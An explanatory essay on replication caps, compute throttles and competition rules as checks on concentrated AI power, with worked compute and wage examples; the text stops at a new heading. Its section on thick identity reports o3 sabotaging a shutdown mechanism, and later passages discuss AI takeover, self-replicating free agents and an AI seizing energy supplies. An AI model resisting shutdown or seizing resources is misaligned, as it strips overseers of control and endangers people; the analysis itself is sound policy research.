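# Replication Caps, Compute Throttles and Competition Rules as Limits on Concentrated AI Power

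## How AI could concentrate power, and three ways to limit it

Power becomes concentrated when a few people gain decisive economic, political or military means. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause this by making powerful people less dependent on everyone else. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might use AI to seize a state, points out that even dictators today rely on soldiers for force and on civil servants for government. Soldiers, civil servants and employees can all refuse to cooperate. If AI systems come to do their work, whoever commands the systems needs fewer people's consent. Everyone else then faces marginalisation, meaning that they lose economic, political or military influence because AI systems provide what they used to provide.

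Lawmakers could try to prevent AI from concentrating power by limiting how many copies of an AI system run, how much computing power the copies use, or how much of either may belong to one company. The effect of each limit would depend on how developers build and run AI systems.

### Weights, instances and computing power

A current AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer processes huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights step by step to improve the model's outputs. Using the finished model is called inference. An operator loads the weights onto chips and gives the model a task. Each running session, with its own task and memory, is an instance. One file can support many instances at once, so it is hard to say what counts as one copy. Some instances answer a single question, while others work as AI agents, which *The 2026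 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as AIs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little to no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on the web or delegating work to other agents.

Whoever has a model's weights can copy them like any other file. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take up one terabyte, and a network link that carries ten gigabits per second would move it in 800 seconds, or about thirteen minutes. The copy has all the abilities of the original as soon as it runs. Each new surgeon, by contrast, needs about thirty years of upbringing, schooling and supervised practice.

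Economists call a good non-rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Korinek and Vipra (2024) apply the term to trained models in *Concentrating Intelligence*. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Others keep the weights private and sell access to instances.

A chip that is busy with one task has less capacity for others, so the supply of computing power ("compute") limits how much work all the copies can do together. Engineers usually measure training in total FLOP and running capacity in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The same chips can often be used for either training models or running them ("inference"), so owners have to divide them between the two. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states, estimates that training has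 recently used nearly 70% of AI data-centre capacity and predicts a shift towards inference over the next five to ten years.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the AI research institute Epoch AI, shows how inference compute translates into work. Epoch estimated that in the autumn of 2025 OpenAI had about 480,000 chips for inference (in Nvidia H100 equivalents), enough for roughly 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed perhaps 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token, the fragment of a word that language models read and write. Epoch combined these estimates with usage figures to reach a median estimate of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

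Epoch then estimated how many tokens equal one person's day of work. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and dividing the daily token total by that figure gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used far more tokens than this to finish software tasks that take people an hour, and dividing by its actual use gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and called the calculation speculative. The interval is so wide that the median deserves little weight on its own. The estimate also covers only tasks that the model could already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees. It is more certain that a digital workforce can grow faster than a human one, because a company can double its stock of chips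 in a year and no country can double its population in that time. Whether such growth would displace human workers is a separate economic question.

### Three possible holders of power

*PowerBench* (2026), a test of how readily language models help users who want to shift power, cites a definition of extreme power concentration by Stead and Hobbs in which some group gains power (acquisition), others lose theirs (disempowerment), and the new arrangement becomes hard to undo (entrenchment). A large market share is therefore not always a dangerous concentration of power. A company does not meet the definition if a rival can overturn its lead next year.

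Most discussion of concentrated AI power focuses on companies. Korinek and Vipra expect that if AI becomes able to do any cognitive task a person can, concentration in the AI market would probably also become power over social and political life. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an existing oligopoly in which five companies control the general-purpose models that other products depend on, because so few firms can afford to train them. That description fits the most advanced models better than AI as a whole. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, much of the world's AI compute is used outside the leading laboratories, although this could change within a few years, mainly through the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic.

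AI can also concentrate power in a government, even one that is not already a dictatorship. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared six AI systems in use under different political regimes, from the United States to China, and found features that enable authoritarian rule in both democracies and autocracies. Systems directed by the executive, particularly in security and military bodies, often escaped formal oversight.

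The remaining possibility is that AI systems themselves hold power and act with little human direction. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their most advanced systems internally, describes how this could happen without anyone planning it if governments come to depend on advanced AI for critical strategic operations. The study also describes a scenario in which a person holds the power instead. In that scenario, a company executive, with a few trusted researchers, has unrestricted access to the next system and uses it to consolidate power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that AI can alter the balance of power among people even when it behaves exactly as its operators intend.

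A rule against one holder can leave the others where they were:

- A court splits a dominant AI company into three. The interior ministry, which runs its own copy of the model to watch political opponents, loses nothing.
- A parliament forbids the police and the army to use AI agents without a judge's approval. The company that makes the agents can still sell them to every employer in the country.
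- A regulator requires a named person to approve each decision that an AI system makes. The system has less independence, and the company that employs the person has as much power as before.

Organizations that hold power through AI can also combine it. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, imagined the three largest AI companies accumulating a critical mass of data and selling it to a government for surveillance. Merger control would not apply to that sale because no companies would be merging. Spreading AI more widely does not make it safe by default either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that wide diffusion raises the question of whether anyone can monitor powerful capabilities, and that the outcome, whether AI is concentrated or widely spread, depends on accountability and on whether people can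 contest decisions.

### Who can check whom

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) distinguishes four actors in society: people, the state, enterprises and a subset of AI systems. Each can exercise economic power, power over what counts as fact, power over how the public interprets facts, authority that rests on consent, and physical force. Each can also check the other three. The table below gives shortened versions of the paper's examples of these checks, with the actor doing the checking on the left.

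| | People | State | Enterprises | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | – | Voting, protest, civil disobedience | Consumer choice, strikes, litigation | Refusal to adopt, adversarial use |
| **State** | Law enforcement, surveillance, coercion | – | Regulation, antitrust enforcement, taxation, procurement | Legislation, bans, export controls, nationalisation, kill switches |
| **Enterprises** | Product design, pricing, targeted marketing | Lobbying, regulatory capture, privatised infrastructure, donations | – | Development, ownership, control of training data, capability throttling |
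| **AI** | Manipulating choices, eroding attention | Outpacing regulation, undermining legitimacy | Automating decisions, price manipulation, market disruption | – |

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues use "check" loosely. The table lists regulatory capture and surveillance alongside voting and litigation, so it shows who can put pressure on whom, whether or not the pressure is welcome. They offer the entries as illustrations and do not measure how well any of them works. They also limit the model to liberal democracies with market economies.

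The table lists "capability throttling" as something that enterprises can do to AI. A company that slows down its own system can speed it up again when a competitor gains on it. The state's direct measures against AI are blunter: it can ban a system, stop exports, take the system over or switch it off. To make throttling last, a legislature would have to require enterprises to do it. Antitrust enforcement is also something the state does to enterprises, in this case those that gain or abuse market power unlawfully. The table does not include a limit on the number of copies of an AI system.

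In the state's column, where the government itself holds the concentrated power, the checks on it come from voters, protesters, companies and AI systems. Any plan that relies on public authorities is at risk in this case, because the government administers caps, throttles and antitrust cases and may exempt itself.

One objection to giving AI its own row is that software has owners, and calling it an actor hides them. Companies have an interest in confusion about who is responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) recalls *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case in British Columbia in which the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument. The paper also describes the suit that California filed on 16 November 2026 after alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, which names the OpenAI Foundation as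 the defendant. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. No court had ruled on this when the paper was written.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reply that their claim is "functional, not ontological". A system counts as an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. When a fraud-detection program flags an account and the bank freezes it, the program has in practice made a decision, whatever its nature. They compare such a system to a corporation, which can own property, make contracts and be sued although nobody believes it has a mind.

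This answers the objection that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat programs as persons, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about owners. When a corporation does harm, a court can award damages from its assets and name its directors. AI systems currently have neither assets nor directors, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues concede that their model alone does not settle who must answer for the harm. The model works best as a map of influence, provided that its users ask who owns and runs each AI system on it.

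### The three levers and their place in law

A **replication cap** is a legal or contractual limit on how many copies of an AI system may exist or run at once.

A **compute throttle** limits the computing power that an AI system or its owner may use, or the speed at which the system may run. It applies to the computing power that the copies run on.

**Competition tools** are merger control, antitrust enforcement, separation of businesses, duties to give rivals access, and similar rules against market power. They apply to ownership of both the models and the chips.

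A measure can succeed against one of these targets and leave another untouched. If a court divides a company's chips and models between two new owners, the same number of instances can still run. A cap on copies leaves the owner in place, and the owner may be able to get more work out of each permitted copy by running it faster. A compute throttle would prevent this, but it has to specify whose computing power it limits, because a developer may rent chips from someone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of who uses AI chips, separate from the institute's estimates of who owns them.

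Competition rules are already law and long predate AI. In 1911, the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil under the Sherman Antitrust Act. Compute throttles exist only in part. US export controls indirectly limit computing power abroad by restricting which foreign buyers can obtain advanced chips. Apart from limits companies set for themselves, general ceilings on how much compute a developer may use domestically, or how fast its systems may run, are only proposals.

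Replication caps are mostly proposals, and Blycha and colleagues set out one in detail. Each AI agent would operate under a legal instrument that software can read and apply. The instrument would state whether the agent may replicate, how many agents it may create, how many generations deep replication may go and on which machines the new agents may run. Software would check every replication against these terms before it took place and register each new agent under a responsible person or organisation. Banks, airlines and other participants would refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

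The proposal has a large gap as a limit on a powerful company. Legislation would require registration as a minimum, but the organisation that deploys the agents would write its own policy on how many to allow. A company that wanted ten million agents could permit them unless a legislature added a ceiling. The proposal is better suited to preventing agents from multiplying without their operator's permission. It also depends on participation, and Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that none of its mechanisms prevents someone from replicating an open-weight model on hardware outside the system.

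Blycha and colleagues report that the United States has ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing new AI models. It would therefore have to change that policy before it could impose a replication cap as a condition of such a licence.

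## What counts as one copy of an AI system

A replication cap has to say what it limits. Lawmakers could choose any of four units:

- a stored weight file
- a running instance
- a registered agent, meaning an AI system whose entry in a register names a responsible person and keeps the same identifier over time
- work done per second, most simply the number of tokens that all the instances together produce

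A company's number of copies depends heavily on which of these units is used. Because one file can support many instances, a cap on files would barely limit how much work the company's AI does. Counting files makes more sense for preventing theft of the weights, since each extra file is another that could be stolen.

Instances are closer to what people usually mean by copies, and companies already count something similar. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published one such count in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports it as about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000 for the company. Neither figure includes the agents that Anthropic's customers run.

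The number of instances can be a poor guide to what they achieve. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine agents, few enough to be allowed under a cap of ten instances, worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem for a total of 800 hours, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they recovered 97% of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The agents spent more hours on it, since two people working forty-hour weeks would have spent only a tenth of the agents' time.

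### How many copies a cluster can run

A worked example shows how far apart the units are. All the figures in it are assumptions. A company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and gets 30% of that speed in practice:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP per second

The company's model uses 10^11 parameters (individual weights) for each token. These are its active parameters. Some large models have many more in total but use only a fraction of them at a time. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, uses a common approximation of two FLOP per parameter for each token, which here makes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. The cluster can then produce:

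3 × 10^19 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 1.5 × 10^8 tokens per second

A cluster that produces 150 million tokens per second can run 3 million instances at 50 tokens per second each, or 1.5 million at 100. A company capped at 1.5 million instances could therefore run each one at the higher speed and lose no output. It could keep raising the speed only to a point, because a language model normally needs the previous token before it can produce the next, which limits how much extra chips can speed up a single instance.

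Three million is an upper bound, mainly because of memory. Each instance keeps intermediate results for the text it has read and written so far, and the chips must hold these alongside the weights. Suppose the model has only the 10^11 active parameters, each parameter takes up one byte, and the model runs on groups of eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The weights take up 100 of a group's 640 gigabytes. To reach 3 million instances across the cluster, each group would have to run 240, which leaves 2.25 gigabytes per instance. If an agent on a long task needs 10 gigabytes, only 54 fit in a group and the cluster holds 675,000.

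For every new token, a group of chips also has to read the weights and each instance's stored results from memory. At 50 tokens per second, a chip with 80 gigabytes of full memory would have to read all of it fifty times a second, or 4 terabytes per second. Nvidia's H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, can read a little over 3 terabytes per second. Shiller includes memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, among the things that limit the value of a high FLOP figure. The calculation also leaves out the computing that agents need to read instructions, documents and the results of their own searches.

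On these assumptions, the company might have one weight file on disk, 12,500 sets of weights loaded into chips (one per group), up to 3 million instances and an output of up to 150 million tokens per second. It could have anywhere from one to 3 million registered agents, depending on the register's rules.

### Hard cases

The table shows how each count would change in five situations that a cap would have to deal with.

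| Situation | Weight files | Running instances | Registered agents | Work per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instance at 500 tokens per second replaces ten at 50 | No change | Ten become one | Ten become one, if each had its own entry | No change |
| An agent starts 17 sub-agents on the same model | No change | One becomes 18 | One or 18, depending on the register | Rises with the tokens they produce |
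| A customer fine-tunes the model | One more, or a small add-on file | No change until the variant runs | One more, if new weights need a new entry | No change until the variant runs |
| A developer trains a smaller model on the larger one's outputs | One more, with different weights | More fit on the same chips | One more for each agent that uses it | More tokens from the same chips |
| An operator pauses an instance and resumes it later | No change | Falls by one, then recovers | No change | Stops, then resumes |

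*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on legal responsibility for AI agents, tells the story of a man in 2030 who accepts Claude's offer to improve his slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself as sub-agents, which work with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI visits the man because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. *How to Count AIs* asks whether the Claudes are one agent, because they began as identical copies, or eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. The company behind Kimi K2.5 already advertises that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

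A cap on instances would count an agent and its seventeen sub-agents as eighteen instances, but a company could get around it by having one instance do the seventeen jobs in turn, or switch among them. The regulator would then see a single session. The law would also have to specify whether it limits the peak or the average number of instances, because sub-agents may be short-lived. If an agent starts seventeen sub-agents for one minute in every hour, its peak is eighteen instances and its average is about 1.3.

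Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on narrower material, such as a bank's own documents. If a regulator counted only identical files as copies, a model would fall outside the cap after the smallest change to its weights. A cap would therefore have to cover every model derived from the original. That is harder when a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. The two models can behave alike without sharing any weights, so a regulator might need the training records to show that one came from the other.

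Distillation also shows why work is hard to measure. If the smaller model has 10^10 active parameters, the cluster in the example can produce ten times as many tokens, enough for 30 million instances by the same upper-bound calculation. A limit in tokens per second would count tokens from both models equally, although the larger model may get more done with each one. A limit in FLOP per second would let the company run ten small instances in place of one large one. The work done per FLOP also depends on the precision of the numbers used. Shiller lists the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 chip as 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.8 × 10^16 with less precise 4-bit numbers. A developer that accepted some loss of quality could do four times as many operations on the same chip.

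Even so, a cap on work per second is harder to evade by rearranging instances than a cap in any of the other three units, because splitting, merging or speeding up instances leaves the total unchanged. But such a cap would be a compute throttle rather than a limit on copies as such.

Pausing allows there to be far more registered agents than running instances. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend, a chatbot that provides companionship, would be active for six hours a week. If people spread their conversations evenly over the week, 28 virtual friends would need only one running instance. In practice, many people would talk to them in the evening, so more instances would be needed at peak times. A limit on running instances would still allow far more virtual friends than the same limit on registered agents.

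An operator can also save an instance's memory and resume from it twice, which turns one agent into two running instances with the same past. A register would need a rule about which of them keeps the old identifier.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. Thin identity connects an AI system's act to the person who should answer for it. Thick identity separates one AI agent from another and follows the same agent over time.

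Thin identity resembles the rules that make banks find out who their customers are. Users who fear liability have a reason to hide their connection to an instance, and starting a new instance is far easier than stealing someone's identity or setting up a shell company. A per-company cap depends on thin identity, because otherwise a company could spread its instances among apparently unrelated owners.

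The case for thick identity begins with the limits of holding people responsible for what AI agents do. Arbel and colleagues argue that an owner who takes reasonable care may still be unable to predict or supervise every decision an agent makes. When a shop employee commits a murder, they note, the employer may sometimes share the blame, but the law also needs to deter the employee. They argue that the law should likewise penalize AI agents, for example by seizing assets that an agent needs for its goals. They maintain that agents need only respond to incentives for this to work, whether or not they are conscious.

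A penalty works only if it reaches the right agent, which Arbel and colleagues illustrate with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty carries on, and the law has to punish both. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the boundaries between agents should follow their goals.

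This is a reasonable principle for liability but a poor one for caps. It would treat a million instances with the same goals as a single agent, so a cap on the number of agents would allow any number of instances as long as they agreed with one another. A replication cap is meant to prevent a huge, unified workforce under one command. To limit a company's AI workforce, a regulator needs to know which instances belong to the company and how much work they do. Thick identity matters more when AI systems themselves might hold power, because a thousand agents with different owners could still be acting together.

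It would be difficult to find out whether two instances pursue the same goals. Arbel and colleagues point out that researchers cannot yet read an agent's goals from its weights and have to infer them from behaviour. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one. An agent can also change gradually as its weights, instructions and memory change, with no obvious point at which it becomes a new agent.

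Arbel and colleagues find some evidence that models distinguish between losing one copy and losing all of them. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already avoided shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The evidence is weak because o3 also resisted less when the instruction referred to "the machine" instead of "yourself". A model this sensitive to wording may be responding to the dramatic phrasing about its only copy rather than acting on a settled view of what it is.

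Existing law does not settle what counts as one copy of an AI system. California's SB 53 requires leading AI developers to assess the risk that a model will evade their control, but according to Arbel and colleagues, it does not specify how to attribute the evasion when the model runs as millions of instances.

They propose a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and every valid act would carry the A-corp's digital certificate. These two requirements would directly establish thin identity.

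Thick identity would have to develop over time. Arbel and colleagues reason that agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so the AI managers of an A-corp would try to share control only with agents that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and fail. Experience with ordinary companies gives some reason to doubt this prediction, since many survive for decades even though their managers and owners want different things.

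A limit on the number of A-corps would not restrict how many instances work inside each one. The proposal could still help with a cap, because A-corps would hold computing power in their own names and a regulator could add it up for each human owner. That total would again measure computing power instead of copies.

### An estimate of the number of digital minds

The choice of unit also affects forecasts of how many AI systems there will be. Shiller estimates the number of "digital minds" up to 2050. These are AI systems with several of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. They don't have to be conscious. Shiller counts the roles that systems fill for people and businesses, so a hundred virtual friends that share one model and one set of chips count as a hundred digital minds.

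Shiller uses two methods to estimate the number of digital minds. The demand method estimates the potential customers and adoption rate for each possible use, such as friends, assistants and employees, and adds up the results. The compute method projects the total speed of the world's AI chips, assumes that digital minds use a certain share of it, and divides that share by the FLOP per second that one mind needs.

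| Year | Demand, median | Demand, high | Compute, moderate | Compute, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 42.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 284 billion |

The highest figure for 2030 is more than 400 times the lowest, and Shiller calls the inputs to the compute method highly speculative. The high figures for demand are probably too high even as an upper estimate, because they add the 97.5th percentiles for every use, as if virtual friends, AI employees and all the others succeeded beyond expectations at once.

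The compute-based counts depend heavily on how much computing speed one mind needs. In the moderate case, digital minds get 0.01% of the world's AI computing speed, and in the optimistic case they get 0.1% of a larger total. Both cases use Llama-2 7B as the benchmark, a small language model from 2023 that needs about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second to run at 100 tokens per second. Shiller also considers a benchmark of 10^15 FLOP per second, an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. Using that benchmark reduces the 2030 count from 44 million minds to about 62,000 on the same chips.

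A third benchmark, for the much larger Llama-3 405B, appears to contain an error. Shiller estimates 8 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 100 tokens per second, but at two FLOP per parameter per token, 405 billion parameters would require only 8.1 × 10^13 FLOP per second. The figures in the table do not depend on this benchmark.

Changing the unit also changes which uses look most important. In the median forecast for demand, the most numerous digital minds are mainly consumer products such as virtual friends, assistants and game characters. When Shiller weights each mind by its hours of activity and by how strongly it shows the five traits, virtual friends and robot pets lead at the median. AI employees and researchers lead in the average forecast, which gives more weight to unlikely but very large outcomes. Demand for companions depends on the number of people, but Shiller sees no clear limit on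 how much research AI could do.

The demand method also leaves out copying by the systems themselves, because it counts only systems that people choose to adopt. Shiller includes a small category of "free agents", AI systems that pursue their own goals with little oversight, and forecasts relatively few of them because there is little reason to build them. Without regulation, some might reproduce, which could lead to very large numbers.

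## Whether unlimited copying would push people aside

The main argument for limiting copies is that people would otherwise lose their income and their influence together. It runs as follows:

1. Copies of an AI system can do most paid work.
2. The number of copies grows with the supply of chips, which companies can expand much faster than a human population grows.
3. Pay for any work that copies can do falls towards the cost of running one more copy.
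4. People's political weight depends on their usefulness as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
5. So people lose both their pay and their political weight.

Nobody has yet shown that AI can do most paid work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models what would happen to the economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) questions this assumption for physical work. Perception and movement come easily to people but may take enormous computing power to automate, while mathematics may take relatively little. If essential physical tasks stay too expensive to automate, people will keep doing them for a long time and retain a share of national income.

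The link between copies and chips is more certain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers a ten-billion-fold growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for more efficient software. For each instance that can run today, ten billion could then run, which is more than the number of people alive. The paper also calculates that if the cost of computing fell to a quarter every year, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. These figures apply to what AI can already do. More advanced systems may need much more computing power, and if most useful work requires those systems, copies will be scarcer than these figures imply.

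### A worked example of wages

Suppose the hourly wage in dollars is 100 minus the number of workers, and employers find copies and people equally good. Sixty people will work at any wage. A copy costs $2 an hour to run. The table shows what each group receives per hour. The employers' gain is what the work is worth to them minus what they pay for it.

| | Copies | Wage | Pay of the 60 people | Copy owners' profit | Employers' gain | Total |
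|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 0 | $40 | $2,400 | $0 | $1,800 | $4,200 |
| Thirty copies | 30 | $10 | $600 | $240 | $4,050 | $4,890 |
| Unlimited copies | 38 | $2 | $120 | $0 | $4,802 | $4,922 |
| A cap of ten | 10 | $30 | $1,800 | $280 | $2,450 | $4,530 |

If copying is unlimited, owners keep adding copies as long as the wage is above $2. They stop at 38 copies, when each one earns only what it costs to run. The sixty people still have jobs, but at a twentieth of their former pay.

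With thirty copies, the owners earn $8 per copy, which is the $10 wage minus the $2 running cost. Employers gain far more, because they now pay $10 instead of $40 for the people too. If employers compete, they will pass some of this gain on to customers through lower prices. Under the cap, the owners earn $28 on each of the ten copies, which is more in total than they earned on thirty. A cap therefore protects wages and also makes the right to run a copy valuable. The owners receive that value unless the government auctions the permits.

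A single owner of all the copies would limit their number even without a cap, because it would earn the most by running 19, which would put the wage at $21. Only competition between owners would drive the wage down to $2.

Copying also raises the group's total from $4,200 to $4,922 an hour, and the cap reduces that total by $392. If the sixty people owned the employers' businesses and the copies, they would be better off without the cap. In the example, copying harms people who have little to live on except their wages.

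The example keeps demand fixed, but demand might grow as the economy gets richer. If the wage became 130 minus the number of workers, sixty people and thirty copies would each earn $40, the same as the people earned before there were any copies. But with unlimited copies at $2 an hour, even a wage of 200 minus the number of workers would fall to $2, because owners would run 138 copies. Growth in demand protects wages only if something limits the number of copies or raises the cost of running them. A chip shortage could raise that cost. If other uses of the chips pushed it up to $50 an hour, the wage at the higher demand would settle at $50, more than the people's original $40.

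In Restrepo's general version of this result, wages converge to the amount that the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work could earn in its best other use, and labour's share of national income converges to zero.

People's share of the total can fall to nearly zero even if their wages rise. If the total in the example grew a thousandfold to $4.2 million an hour and the wage doubled to $80, the sixty people would together earn $4,800 an hour, and their share would fall from 57% to about 0.1%. They would be richer than before, but the economy would barely change if they stopped working.

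Some of their jobs might also survive. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, without which growth would slow, from supplementary work, which growth does not depend on. The economy automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) reports the suggestion that much of today's work may never be automated, because owners of computing power will have more important uses for it. This is a reason to expect fewer lay-offs than the simple argument implies, but not to expect workers to have much bargaining power, since the remaining jobs matter least to growth.

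### From economic to political weight

The argument that people who lose pay would also lose political influence relies mainly on a comparison with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and need little tax from their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments may similarly become less responsive to people once AI systems run administration, security and justice. Citizens could keep their formal rights and still lose influence, because they would find it hard to understand or criticise decisions that AI systems carry out. The same systems would help governments predict and prevent unrest.

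*Position* (2026), a proposal for a tax on AI tokens, applies the comparison to public revenue. It argues that governments lose their incentive to look after citizens if most revenue comes from taxes on AI capital instead of workers. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend part of their oil income on their citizens. They are better evidence that a government can keep people comfortable while giving them little say. Oil income does not always leave citizens with little say, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

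The comparison therefore supports only a weaker version of the argument's premise. Governments that don't need their citizens can ignore them more easily, but strong institutions may prevent this. If voters still have power when wages fall, they can tax the gains from copying and share them out. *Position* concludes that governments should pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so.

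People could also lose their military usefulness before their economic usefulness. A government with AI-controlled weapons might no longer need soldiers while most civilians still had well-paid jobs.

### The reply from trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, dispute the idea that people must lose their economic value once AI is better at everything. They use the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant who would do Alice's taxes for $300. Alice could do them herself in half an hour, faster than Betty, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she hires Betty. Betty has a comparative advantage because she gives up less than Alice does by spending time on taxes.

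The example depends on there being only one Alice. If she could run a copy of herself for $100 an hour, the copy would do the taxes for $50. Betty would keep the job only if there were always more legal work at $1,000 an hour than Alices to do it.

Salib and Goldstein recognise that AI systems can copy themselves and so will not run short of time, but they expect chips or energy to run short. Trade can then continue if the AI lacks some resource that human workers use little of, and if each extra unit of that resource remains very valuable to it. They imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it does better to use every chip for finding primes and hire people to maintain its servers. It can pay them with something it can produce easily, such as the formula for a vaccine.

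If the AI is short of energy rather than chips, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve, because people need energy to live and, by assumption, the AI needs less of it than they do for the same work. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors, after which chips could be the scarce resource again. That could happen, but a legislature cannot count on chips being scarcer than energy.

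The proposal's larger purpose is to prevent violent conflict with AI systems whose goals differ from people's. It would give such systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. In its model, a side that attacks a passive opponent gains 5,000 and ends the game, while each small trade gives both sides 3 and lets the game continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more from trading than it would have from attacking.

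The model ignores discounting, the lower value that people and perhaps AI systems put on later gains. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade, but that is true only for discount rates below 0.06% per round. At higher rates, the total value of all future trades never reaches 5,000. This limit is easy to meet if a round lasts a day, since it is then about 20% a year, but it is far too low if a round lasts a year. The peace also depends on people continuing to have something to sell, because the gain of 3 per trade must last.

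Salib and Goldstein compare trade between people and AI systems with trade between countries that differ in productivity. Foreign trade has helped some poor countries grow very quickly, and they expect cheap inventions from AI could do the same for the economy where people trade with one another.

Critics reply that companies can manufacture AI workers on demand, whereas a trading country's workforce grows slowly. When South Korea began exporting to the United States, American firms could not manufacture another hundred million American workers to do the same jobs more cheaply. With AI, a company can add chips whenever a copy earns more than it costs. Each addition reduces the scarcity that gave people their comparative advantage. Comparative advantage still guarantees that people could sell their work at some price, but that price may be too low to live on.

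This objection is strongest over the long run, because chip factories and power stations take years to build and copies may remain scarce for much of that time. Salib and Goldstein also mention that sectors that depend on human labour could become a larger share of the economy as everything else becomes cheap, as happened when farming and manufacturing became more productive in the twentieth century. That would help people as long as customers wanted something that only people could supply.

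Salib and Goldstein's own proposal excludes a right for AI systems to reproduce, because copies could soon outnumber people by orders of magnitude and coordinate with one another, which could destroy the incentives for peaceful trade. But this would not stop a company from making the copies itself. If the danger comes from the number of copies, the restriction would have to cover owners as well.

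Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a shorter essay by the same authors, argues that AI systems would work harder and invent more if they could keep some of what they earned. It cites evidence that abolishing serfdom raised Russian industrial output by 39% to 86%. The comparison with AI is doubtful, because a landowner could not retrain a reluctant serf or replace him with a more willing copy. The essay replies that AI is difficult to monitor and punish, and that owners would still lack information about where its work was most valuable.

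The essay accepts that AI systems might come to consume half of all resources. People would still gain once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. If the rights added one percentage point to annual growth, that would take about 70 years. If AI systems consumed 99% of resources, the economy would have to be a hundred times as large. To address inequality, the essay proposes taxing large fortunes, whether people or AI systems hold them. This only works while people have enough political weight to impose the tax, and the marginalisation argument is that they would lose that weight.

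### A model of dependence

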